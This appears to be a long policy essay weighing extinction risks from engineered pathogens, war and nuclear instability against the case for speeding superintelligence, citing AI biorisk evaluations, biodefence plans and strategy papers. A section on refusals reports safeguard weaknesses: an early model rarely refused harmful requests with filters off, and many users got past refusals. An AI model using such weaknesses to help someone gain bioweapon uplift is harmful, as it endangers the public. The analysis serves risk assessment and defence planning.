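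The company was less sure about an earlier model, Mythos 5. When it released the model in June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. A model below the threshold can therefore still help a government programme significantly. That matters for extinction because a well-resourced programme is more likely than a novice to create something new.

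OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test in which two leading experts on pandemics used a version of the model without safeguards to look for ideas for new biological threats. They reported that the model had trouble combining known concepts into anything "creative or novel". They had kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge who was just starting out, so the test would not show whether a specialist who already had a promising idea could get more from the model.

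### Forecasts of epidemics

None of these tests measures the probability of an attack. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In its study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. When the experts assumed that LLMs had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%. When they also assumed safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to about 0.4%.

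Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and an annual risk of 1.5% to about 14%. With the safeguards, the ten-year risk would be about 4%. If the experts are right and the safeguards work, governments and companies could avoid most of the added danger by introducing them, without slowing AI down.

The conditions in the study were not remote, as o3's results on virology questions show. But good test scores may not raise the risk as much as the experts thought. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the participants without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. In the trial, AI made no visible difference to the success rate. The institute's experts may also have wrongly assumed that a model that answers well will make its users competent.

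*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from attackers who act alone. In its scenario, AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a moderately complex pathogen by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

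In the laboratory trial, meeting the first condition, a rise of 10 percentage points, would have meant about 13 of the 77 people with AI completing the core tasks, but only four did. So the mid-2025 AI models probably did not meet the condition, at least for novices given eight weeks. The risk model is still useful because anyone can insert the result of a newer trial.

### AI and the pace of biology

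The argument against hurrying superintelligence depends more on general progress than on direct help, and the evidence for general progress so far is mostly individual successes.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of the designs worked. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast on managing biological risks from AI, calls the experiment a warning sign but stresses that these viruses do not infect humans. The experiment shows that AI can write a working genome for a simple virus, but not whether it could write one for a virus that infects people, whose cells and immune systems are much more complicated.

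General-purpose models are also becoming able to design proteins, the molecules that carry out many of the functions of living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without using specialised biology software for the designs. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five of their targets, though specialised models had helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

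Credit is even harder to assign in another case. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. If Claude mainly built on those findings, the case is better evidence that AI can assist scientists than that it can replace them. For the pace of biology, credit matters less than how much sooner the discovery came because of AI. The group's four years of work suggest that AI did not save all of that time, but they don't show how much it saved.

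AI models are improving quickly on their developers' own tests. According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind-6 completed 61.3% of a set of tasks from practising scientists, up from 44.0% for the previous version, and its score in medicinal chemistry rose from 28.9% to 49.6%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using the most computing power for reasoning that it tried.

Two of Anthropic's tests suggest that AI models improve more easily at designing proteins than at predicting which ones will work in a laboratory. On the design test, which a computer scores on features such as whether the protein is likely to fold properly, Mythos 5 scored 40.4% in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% in September. On the other test, which compares the model's ranking of candidate proteins with laboratory results, the score rose only from 48.2% to 49.3%. Two tests over three months are limited evidence, but they fit the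 general pattern that AI can produce more designs than before, while scientists still have to make and test them.

Slow experiments limit how far AI can speed up research as a whole. Better predictions would reduce the number of experiments needed, and robots could run the rest around the clock. OpenAI has begun to test both possibilities. Turner describes an evaluation, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In another evaluation, outside researchers asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, and a simulation can leave out many of the small things that go wrong with living cells.

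Nobody seems to have measured how much AI has sped up biology as a whole. The successes make some acceleration very plausible, but they fall far short of showing the tenfold speed-up in the essay's example.

### How well refusals and access limits hold up

Developers use two main safeguards to keep a model from directly helping with misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are automated filters that check requests and answers. Both work much of the time, but neither is fully reliable.

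In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version with the filters switched off rarely refused a set of requests that earlier models had tended to refuse. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026, less than three weeks before the release, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. Versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the second layer of protection worked when the first, the model's own refusals, failed. The outside testers also found the weakness in time for OpenAI to fix it. But the early version had refused less reliably than older models, so safety does not automatically improve with each release.

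Refusals also failed to stop many users of earlier models. In the computer-based trial with novices, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model whose published weights anyone can download and run, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are averages across many kinds of harm, including ones unrelated to biology. If each harmful request had an independent 11.1% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have a 69% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, and one successful answer is rarely enough for a whole project, but the example shows why a refusal rate that sounds high may offer little protection against someone who keeps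 trying. Beam also failed to comply with nearly a fifth of the harmless requests, so stricter refusals would make it less useful to ordinary users.

Companies can avoid some of this trade-off by restricting who gets access. To use GPT-Rosalind-6, an organisation must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences and controls on which of its staff can use the model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access programmes, and offers the public the same model with stricter safeguards under the name Fable 5.1. Such restrictions keep out most anonymous users but do less to stop a dishonest person inside a legitimate organisation.

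In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and points out that no law required the company to act. Research that could support a weapon may also have a peaceful purpose, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building one. They show that a company can detect some worrying use by trained scientists, but they don't show how much it misses.

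Refusals and access limits do little once someone has a capable model's weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can choose which filters to use and retrain the model to behave differently. Keeping a model closed therefore delays access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it. In late 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is for general ability, and the lag in biology could be different, particularly if developers of open models leave some biological data out of training.

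If the lag is three months, restrictions on a closed model that first reached a dangerous ability in January would protect people until about April. Even a lag of a year would be short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or refit buildings to clean their air. The delay still helps, because defenders can use the closed model during those months. But the forecast that safeguards would cut the annual risk from 1.5% to about 0.4% is hard to rely on unless the safeguards also cover open models.

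### The distance to extinction

The events in these forecasts are far smaller than extinction. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000 worldwide. In the model of lone attackers, an added risk of 0.85 percentage points leads to 12,000 additional deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An epidemic of that size would be a terrible disaster, but more than 99.9% of humanity would survive it.

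Multiplying forecasts gives a rough estimate of the annual extinction risk. The specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a 3.9% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction if it killed more than 80 million people, and the superforecasters gave 0.2%. The 1.5% annual risk is for epidemics that kill 100,000 people, most of which would never become that large. If one in fifty did, the extinction risk would be about 0.001% a year using the specialists' figure and about 0.00006% using the superforecasters'. Nobody has measured that fraction, and one in fifty could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

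More trials with novices would not fill this gap, because a novice who succeeded would most likely make something specialists can already make. Extinction would probably require a new kind of pathogen, so the more relevant evidence is how well AI helps experts develop new ideas and how quickly it advances biology. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out.

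The experts reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are poor at coming up with new threats. This is therefore more reassuring about extinction than anything in the trials with novices, but it may not stay true for long. Companies are working hard to remove this weakness, because models that can produce original scientific ideas would be extremely valuable for medicine.

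## Whether defenses can keep pace before superintelligence

An AI that could produce original biological ideas would also help the people who design vaccines, sensors and air filters. But even if an AI could design a vaccine on request, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. These steps are a problem for a common reply to fears about the transition period, which is that AI will strengthen defence as fast as attack. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, caricatures this reply with an AI enthusiast who answers a warning about bioweapons with "I can just ask my AI to make a vaccine".

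### The offense-defense balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, stress that the relative ease of attack and defence depends on the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and who is involved. Biology therefore has no single balance between the two. For example, an attacker would find it much easier to kill a thousand people than to kill everyone.

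One way to compare defense with attack is to divide what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to succeed despite that defense. A higher ratio means an easier attack. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, gave 80,000 Hours the example of smallpox. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population. He put the cost of producing a comparable virus at $100,000 to $1 million, which makes the ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 to one.

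The ratio can change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with a model of software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender each find some at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can expect to be left with:

usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × (100 − flaws the defender finds) ÷ 100

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find the same number of them. If each finds 10, the attacker will on average have 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each finds 50, then falls to 9 at 90 and zero at 100. Equal improvements help the attacker at first, while the defender is still missing many flaws, and help the defender later, once it finds nearly all of them. Giving both sides the same AI could therefore make matters worse before it made them better.

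The defender reaches the favourable part of the curve only if the number of gaps to cover is limited. In biology, that number depends on whether the defender tries to cover every pathogen or every route into the body. *The four pillars*, a biodefence plan from October 2025, argues that nobody could be confident of having listed every dangerous pathogen, and that most such lists would have left out mirror bacteria. But any pathogen has to enter the body to harm it, and there are only a few ways in. According to the plan, the airborne route is the hardest to protect. A good filter stops a particle whether or not anyone knows what it is, so a defender who covers the routes doesn't need a complete list of pathogens.

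It is roughly true that an attacker trying to start an epidemic has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one success. For extinction it is closer to the reverse, because the attack has to succeed against every community and the defence has to hold in only some of them. Snyder-Beattie imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. If an attacker infects the first person, the defender may be unable to save them but can wall off the other nine. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, would for decades have got through no matter how much the defender spent. On his account, biological attackers have a huge cost advantage, but a defender willing to pay can still protect most people.

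Some writers expect offense and defense to stay roughly balanced without deliberate effort. Tabarrok's case relies partly on a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that such deaths don't measure the balance. For instance, countries may fight less when attack becomes easier, which would keep the graph flat. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance to predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil production peaked. The analogy is reasonable for dangers that grow gradually, since people buy more protection as their losses mount, much as high prices lead companies to look for more oil. It is a poor guide to extinction, because people can't adjust after it happens.

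### The comparison with cybersecurity

A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* hopes, based on experience with software, that a short head start is enough for defenders. This partly carries over to biology. Developers can give vaccine researchers and public health agencies early access to a model, as they do with security teams. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders benefit when both sides' tools tend to discover the same flaws. If everyone using AI systems tended to find the same few biological threats, defenders would know what to prepare for.

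The comparison with software security fails because vaccines take longer to test and distribute than patches. A software company writes a patch once and millions of computers copy it at almost no cost, but every dose of a vaccine has to be made, transported and injected. A programmer can test a patch on a spare machine and withdraw it if it fails, whereas a vaccine trial needs volunteers and months of observation. If cases double every three days, a month's delay allows them to grow about a thousandfold.

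A head start is useful only if defenders can put their defenses in place before it ends. Open-weight models lag by an average of three months, which is plenty of time to patch a program. Expanding production of even simple physical goods takes longer. A US government project to expand the manufacture of medical gloves may run for up to 24 months, according to Everglade's *BARDA Nitrile Glove Manufacturing Capacity RPP 26‑09‑Gloves* (2026).

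Biological defences have one advantage over software defences, which is that they go out of date more slowly. Companies keep adding new code, and new flaws with it, but the way people breathe hardly changes. A filter that removes small particles from the air in 2026 will still do so in 2040. Defences that take a long time to build are therefore worth having, provided people start on them early enough.

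### Respirators

Respirators depend least on knowing the pathogen. A respirator's protection factor is how many times it reduces the particles its wearer breathes in, so a factor of 100 lets through 1%. *The four pillars* gives these rough figures:

| Equipment | Price | Daily cost per wearer over six months | Protection factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | Under 10 |
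| Disposable N95 | 50 cents to $1 | 25–50 cents | 10–100 |
| Elastomeric respirator | $20–80 | 10–50 cents | 100–1,000 or more |
| Powered respirator | $600–2,500 | $5–15 | About 10,000 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 | About 1 million |

The plan favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable mask with replaceable filters. If it filters exhaled as well as inhaled air, each wearer's mask cuts transmission a hundredfold, so transmission between two wearers falls ten thousandfold. The plan estimates that measles, which is exceptionally contagious, infects on average at most one person every four minutes in a typical workplace. With these respirators, it would infect at most one every 40,000 minutes, or about four weeks of continuous exposure. The calculation assumes that everyone wears the respirator properly and that the danger comes from other people. Exposure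 to mirror bacteria in soil and dust would fall only a hundredfold, because only the wearer's own mask would filter them.

The plan draws on studies suggesting that protecting 12 to 45 million workers would keep essential services in the United States running while everyone else stayed home. It aims to stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for under $500 million, or less than $17 each. At $50 each, a price the plan uses elsewhere, they would cost $1.5 billion, so the target depends on much cheaper bulk purchases. Some overseas manufacturers claim prices below $5. One commenter asked whether the budget also covered getting respirators to workers within 24 hours, which would require storing them in the right places and protecting them from theft during a global emergency.

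Two US government departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, or 9% of the plan's target. The national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95s in 2022. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that those N95s would barely last 50 million essential workers ten days if each worker used one a day.

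Factories could not make up the difference quickly. According to AMMA's *American Medical Manufacturers Urge New York to Prioritize U.S.-Made N95 Respirators*, the trade group's members could produce up to 1.5 billion N95s a year in an emergency. Fifty million workers using one a day would go through that year's output in 30 days. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommends stockpiling reusable respirators instead, because one can replace hundreds of disposable masks.

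AI could help design masks that fit more faces, or plan deliveries. US regulators have already become faster. They took an average of 100 days to process a respirator application in 2024, but 65 days from mid-May 2025 (AMMA, 2026). Getting someone to pay is the slow part. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* outlines a two-to-three-year campaign to persuade a single government to build an adequate stockpile. A campaign that began in late 2026 would end a year or two after the plan's deadline.

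### Clean indoor air

People have to take off their respirators to eat and sleep, so they also need safe places to do both. Filters remove particles from indoor air, and germicidal ultraviolet light kills or disables microbes. According to *The four pillars*, installing far-UVC, one form of this light, should not require major changes to existing buildings. Like respirators, filters and germicidal light work even if nobody has identified the pathogen, but they don't rely on people remembering to put anything on.

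In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out within two months because buildings filter their air and 60% of people follow simple advice. They put on masks when a pocket sensor detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. If that 60% were perfectly protected, each case would lead to 40% as many new ones. The outbreak would then shrink even with imperfect filters, as long as they had already brought the average below 2.5 new cases per existing case.

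In 2025 the world was far from this. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens that can keep out biological threats, but they hold only about 0.2% of the world's population. For everyone else, *The four pillars* proposes a guidebook or AI assistant that would help ordinary people adapt a building within two weeks, cutting their exposure to pathogens in the environment by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. It budgets $5–10 million a year to develop and test the instructions, which would not cover adapting millions of buildings.

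The plan also suggests using disinfectant vapours that American factories already make in large quantities, though it calls for more studies of their safety and effectiveness. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) is more modest and recommends quickly installing filters, ventilation and germicidal light in vital workplaces during a crisis, and housing key workers on site.

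AI could tailor instructions to a particular house and the materials in it, but people would still have to do the work, many of them in the same two weeks.

### Early detection

Respirators help only if people know when to wear them. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can find a pathogen nobody was looking for. *The four pillars* calls for recognising every new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, that means detecting it by the time about 0.1% of people have caught it. The plan estimates that an initial programme would cost under $100 million a year.

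Even that would be too late for many people. One person in a thousand is 8 million people worldwide, and half the world would be infected after nine more doublings, or 27 days. Detection this late could keep a slow, symptomless disease from causing extinction, but not from causing an enormous disaster.

In 2025, monitoring of this kind was still at the pilot stage. One group, the NAO, pays passers-by in busy public places a small sum to swab their own noses. A scientist in Nigeria, commenting on the plan, wrote that many places have no central sewers to sample. His laboratory owns a suitable sequencing machine but struggles to afford its supplies. In February 2026, *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs 2026) still listed modernising disease surveillance among the tasks for Congress and the US government.

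AI can speed up the analysis. According to the plan, defenders should win in the long run because recognising something dangerous should be easier than creating it. That is plausible once someone has sequenced a sample, but AI can't find a pathogen in a city that collects no samples, and it can't make people act on the result. Another commenter wondered how many people would take drastic precautions after hearing that something strange was spreading through the wastewater without causing symptoms. That might depend on who told them, and only 17% of Americans trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time, according to a 2025 Pew survey that Big Think cites.

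### Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones. Screening requires more knowledge of the pathogen than filtering air does, since the company has to recognise the danger in an order, but it can stop a weapon before it exists. Snyder-Beattie points out that someone with instructions from an AI still has to obtain physical materials, which gives society another chance to intervene.

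In 2025 his programme was paying for work on better screening methods and on how to write screening into regulation, so neither was finished. AI could help companies assess unfamiliar sequences. *The four pillars* argues that AI good enough to disguise a pathogen should be equally good at spotting the disguise. But better software makes no difference at a company that doesn't screen, and customers who want to avoid screening will look for such a company. Screening also does little to stop governments that can make their own DNA, or to prevent accidents in approved laboratories.

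The Forecasting Research Institute's experts judged screening only in combination with safeguards on AI models, so their forecast doesn't show how much screening would achieve alone.

### Vaccines and drugs

Most vaccines and drugs have to match the pathogen, so developers can't finish them until they know what it is. Governments are trying to reduce this dependence. ASPR (2026), the US agency that prepares for health emergencies, attributes about 65% of its estimated five-year need for medical countermeasures to emerging diseases and to products that work against several threats. Up to thirteen products should enter the national stockpile by 2029. The agency also says the budget has not kept up with the cost of everything the stockpile is supposed to hold.

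*The four pillars* speculates that a general defence may exist. Most antibiotics and antivirals work by sticking to some essential part of a microbe's machinery. If everything that copies itself has such a part, defenders who could cheaply make any molecule could stop any pathogen. An attacker could make harmful molecules too, but those molecules would not multiply. Even if the idea is right, the molecule has to be harmless to people and available in vast quantities. Snyder-Beattie estimates that if the United States devoted all its antibiotic production, including what it now makes for farm animals, to protecting people from mirror bacteria, it could cover only about 10% of Americans.

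AI has the most to offer in finding the right molecule, because that is a hard scientific problem. But even a countermeasure devised by a superintelligence would need trials and factories, which would slow it down. In November 2026, ASPR (2026) described how it was mapping American manufacturing plants and asking companies where production could continue if a plant closed. Such planning matters as much in a pandemic as a new drug does. AI could help with it, but building a second factory would still take time.

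AI therefore does most to speed up defences tailored to particular pathogens, and least for respirators and filters, which engineers already understand well and which mainly need funding and installation. This weakens the case that defence will automatically keep pace with AI. It also means that governments could buy a good deal of protection now, without waiting for better AI.

### Steering technology toward defence

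Differential technological development means favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones, for example by putting protections in place before a threat arrives. The order matters because the same invention can be far more harmful in an unprepared world. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of an effective missile shield, whose consequences depend heavily on whether it comes before or after many countries deploy long-range missiles. Similarly, a new airborne pathogen would be less dangerous if most buildings already cleaned their air.

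Nielsen calls his own version "coceleration", which means accelerating both safety and technical ability. He warns that it may have a limit, because some weapons might be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. The only protection would then be to suppress the research that leads to them.

Buterin's version is defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to build technologies that favour defence without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks these two aims support each other because free societies do well when defence is easy, whereas when it is hard, people tend to end up at war and then under whoever is strongest. Defensive acceleration offers a way around the 2026 essay's choice between biological danger and total control. According to 80,000 Hours, the idea has some practical support, including a start-up programme at the incubator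 Entrepreneur First.

Decentralisation suits some of the measures better than others. Anyone can buy a respirator or an air filter, and it will protect them whatever their government does. DNA screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part, which almost certainly requires a central rule.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that these defences might take too long to build. Half a century might be enough to build them all, but his critics expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. On that timeline, accelerating good technology would be too slow unless governments also held back the dangerous kind. Buterin's preferred answer is legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He thinks a year of wartime-level effort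 could be worth a hundred years of complacency, though the years after COVID-19 suggest that such effort is hard to sustain.

Developers could also steer AI towards monitoring and protection, for example through the data they collect for training. The commenter on the 2026 essay who proposed this conceded that it is hard to favour some uses over others, and harder to get several powers to keep doing so. Buterin sees a similar problem with restraint in general, because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as it has in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

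Rivalry is a much greater obstacle to slowing dangerous technology than to building protection. A country that limits its use of AI in risky biology may lose its lead and still face the danger if a rival does not do the same. Stockpiling respirators, however, makes a country's workers safer whatever its rivals do, and gives those rivals little reason to feel threatened. Cunningham (2025) summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's theory that an arms race depends partly on whether countries can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Air filters are clearly defensive, but a secret laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens to make vaccines is much easier to mistake for a weapons programme.

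A race to build the most capable AI takes attention and money away from biological defenses. The competing companies have little to gain from making masks, and governments that fear losing the race may prefer to spend on computing power.

### If the defences work

Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could reduce the risk from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. If it halved the extinction risk, a ten-year delay of an aligned superintelligence would add about 0.11 percentage points of risk instead of 0.23, at the rate implied by the tournament specialists. A twenty-year transition period with a hazard of 0.2% a year would carry a risk of about 2% instead of 3.9%. If the defences cut the risk tenfold, these figures would fall to about 0.02 points and 0.4%. Good protection therefore weakens the biological arguments for and against hurrying by the same proportion.

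People who want to slow AI down can still point to the danger of losing control of it, but those who want to speed it up for the sake of survival need some other extinction risk that superintelligence would remove. Engineered pathogens were their best candidate. They could still argue for speed on medical grounds, but that argument isn't about preventing extinction.

The isolated communities that could save humanity from extinction could be whole countries. A commenter on *The four pillars*, who has studied how islands fared during COVID-19, says that places that kept the virus out had fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, with broadly no difference in economic growth. He wants island countries to plan their border closures in advance. Japan, Australia, Taiwan and New Zealand alone have about 175 million people, and humanity would survive an engineered disease if even one of them kept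 it out.

Closed borders would not keep out mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie estimates that releasing them would have a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe, but not necessarily more than 80%. Respirators and sealed rooms would mostly give people time to find a medical solution, which may not exist. Such a threat would greatly strengthen both the case for a superintelligence that could find one and the case against speeding up the science that makes these organisms possible.

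## Other routes to extinction in the same period

Besides engineered pathogens, the main dangers that superintelligence might remove are war, autonomous weapons and the breakdown of governments. As with pathogens, AI could make all of these worse before superintelligence arrives. They are a reason to develop superintelligence sooner only if doing so would lower the total risk they pose.

### Direct causes and risk factors

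A direct cause of extinction, such as a large enough asteroid, could kill everyone by itself. What Ord calls a risk factor makes a direct cause more likely or leaves people less able to survive it. A war between great powers is mostly a risk factor, because it would probably leave survivors but could lead governments to restart biological weapons programmes and stop warning each other about new diseases.

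The extinction risk that a factor adds is roughly:

added risk = chance of the factor × (extinction risk with it − extinction risk without it)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a war in the next decade, and that it would raise the risk of extinction by pathogen from 0.2% to 1%. The chance of war then adds 0.08 percentage points to that risk. This figure can be added to a separate estimate of biological risk only if that estimate leaves out pathogens released in wartime. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics presumably includes them, so adding the two would count some of the risk twice.

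### A war to stop superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why a country might attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds. A rival that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control, the AI would threaten everyone. A government that waited would risk its survival either way, so it has a reason to act while it still can.

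They expect this to produce a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country would bid for dominance, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in model training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. They hope the threat of the milder steps will make the worst ones unnecessary.

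Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticized this plan early on in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argue that there is no clear point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Each government would grow more suspicious of the other, and either might start a war over a misunderstanding. Mazarr adds that nuclear peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

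AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to critics by arguing that states will feel threatened whatever strategists recommend. Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. That is a good reason to expect governments to consider sabotage, but it doesn't make sabotage safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if countries protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left for stopping them.

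*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the same rivalry. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.) When the model includes the dangers of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology, the rivals may have reason to cooperate in limiting that spread.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to Import AI, a newsletter that quotes the study, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect advanced AI to change the balance of power quickly and give whoever develops it first a lasting advantage. This suggests that faster AI development raises the yearly risk of such an attack.

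*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether a faster pace also raises the total risk. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She would shorten that period, provided governments could follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself causes crises because companies and governments cut corners. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, and AI could change the military situation within months.

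If a slow race lasts 15 years and the chance of war is 0.5% each year, the total risk is about 7.2%. A three-year race would carry a total risk of 5.9% if the yearly chance were 2%, and 11.5% if it were 4%. The shorter race is safer only if its yearly chance of war is less than about five times that of the slow race. Kreps's argument therefore gives little support to a secret sprint, which would shorten the race but leave rivals uncertain.

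Such a war would threaten extinction mainly if it turned nuclear, and Vermeer's team at RAND thought that even detonating every existing warhead would most likely leave survivors. If one war in ten became a full nuclear exchange and one exchange in a hundred caused extinction, a 7.2% chance of war would add about 0.007 percentage points of extinction risk. Both fractions are guesses, but if they are roughly right, humanity would be much more likely to survive such a war, even a catastrophic one, than to go extinct.

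An aligned superintelligence would not necessarily end the danger. RAND's study finds that a country is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The first country to build AGI might attack rivals that were about to catch up. A dominant superintelligence could perhaps disable their projects without a war, but rivals fear that kind of domination. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that national pride may make leaders reluctant to give up sovereignty even when global coordination requires it.

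The danger of preventive war also exists only because countries are trying to build superintelligence. If they build it in 2030 instead of 2040, they face the confrontation ten years earlier rather than avoiding it. Preventive war is therefore mostly a risk created by the race, and it would be odd to count it among the dangers that winning the race would prevent.

Successful deterrence could also prolong the biological risk. According to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it, and might hold back only the most advanced systems for a while. Less advanced AI could then keep speeding up biology, while the AI that might prevent a plague would arrive later. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by also proposing to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists.

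### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on an attacker's fear of retaliation. Countries hide some of their missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that no first strike can destroy them all. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could help find these hidden forces, for example by combining data from many sensors.

The attacker would have to find nearly everything. The table shows the chance that at least one of ten submarines survives, assuming that the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others:

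| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one survives |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% |

A single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Against ten submarines, even a 99% chance of destroying each one would leave the attacker with almost a one in ten chance that at least one survives. In practice the chances are not independent, because a better sensor might expose every submarine at once or a good decoy might hide them all.

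The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could make such an attack reliable, because nobody can rehearse it under real conditions and the defender can use decoys, move forces at random or keep some systems off computer networks. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), a RAND report, gives this view some support by advising the American military to use AI for deception, among other things. AI may therefore help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching.

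A false belief about AI could still start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A government that thought it was about to lose its hidden forces might use them first. Or it might prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

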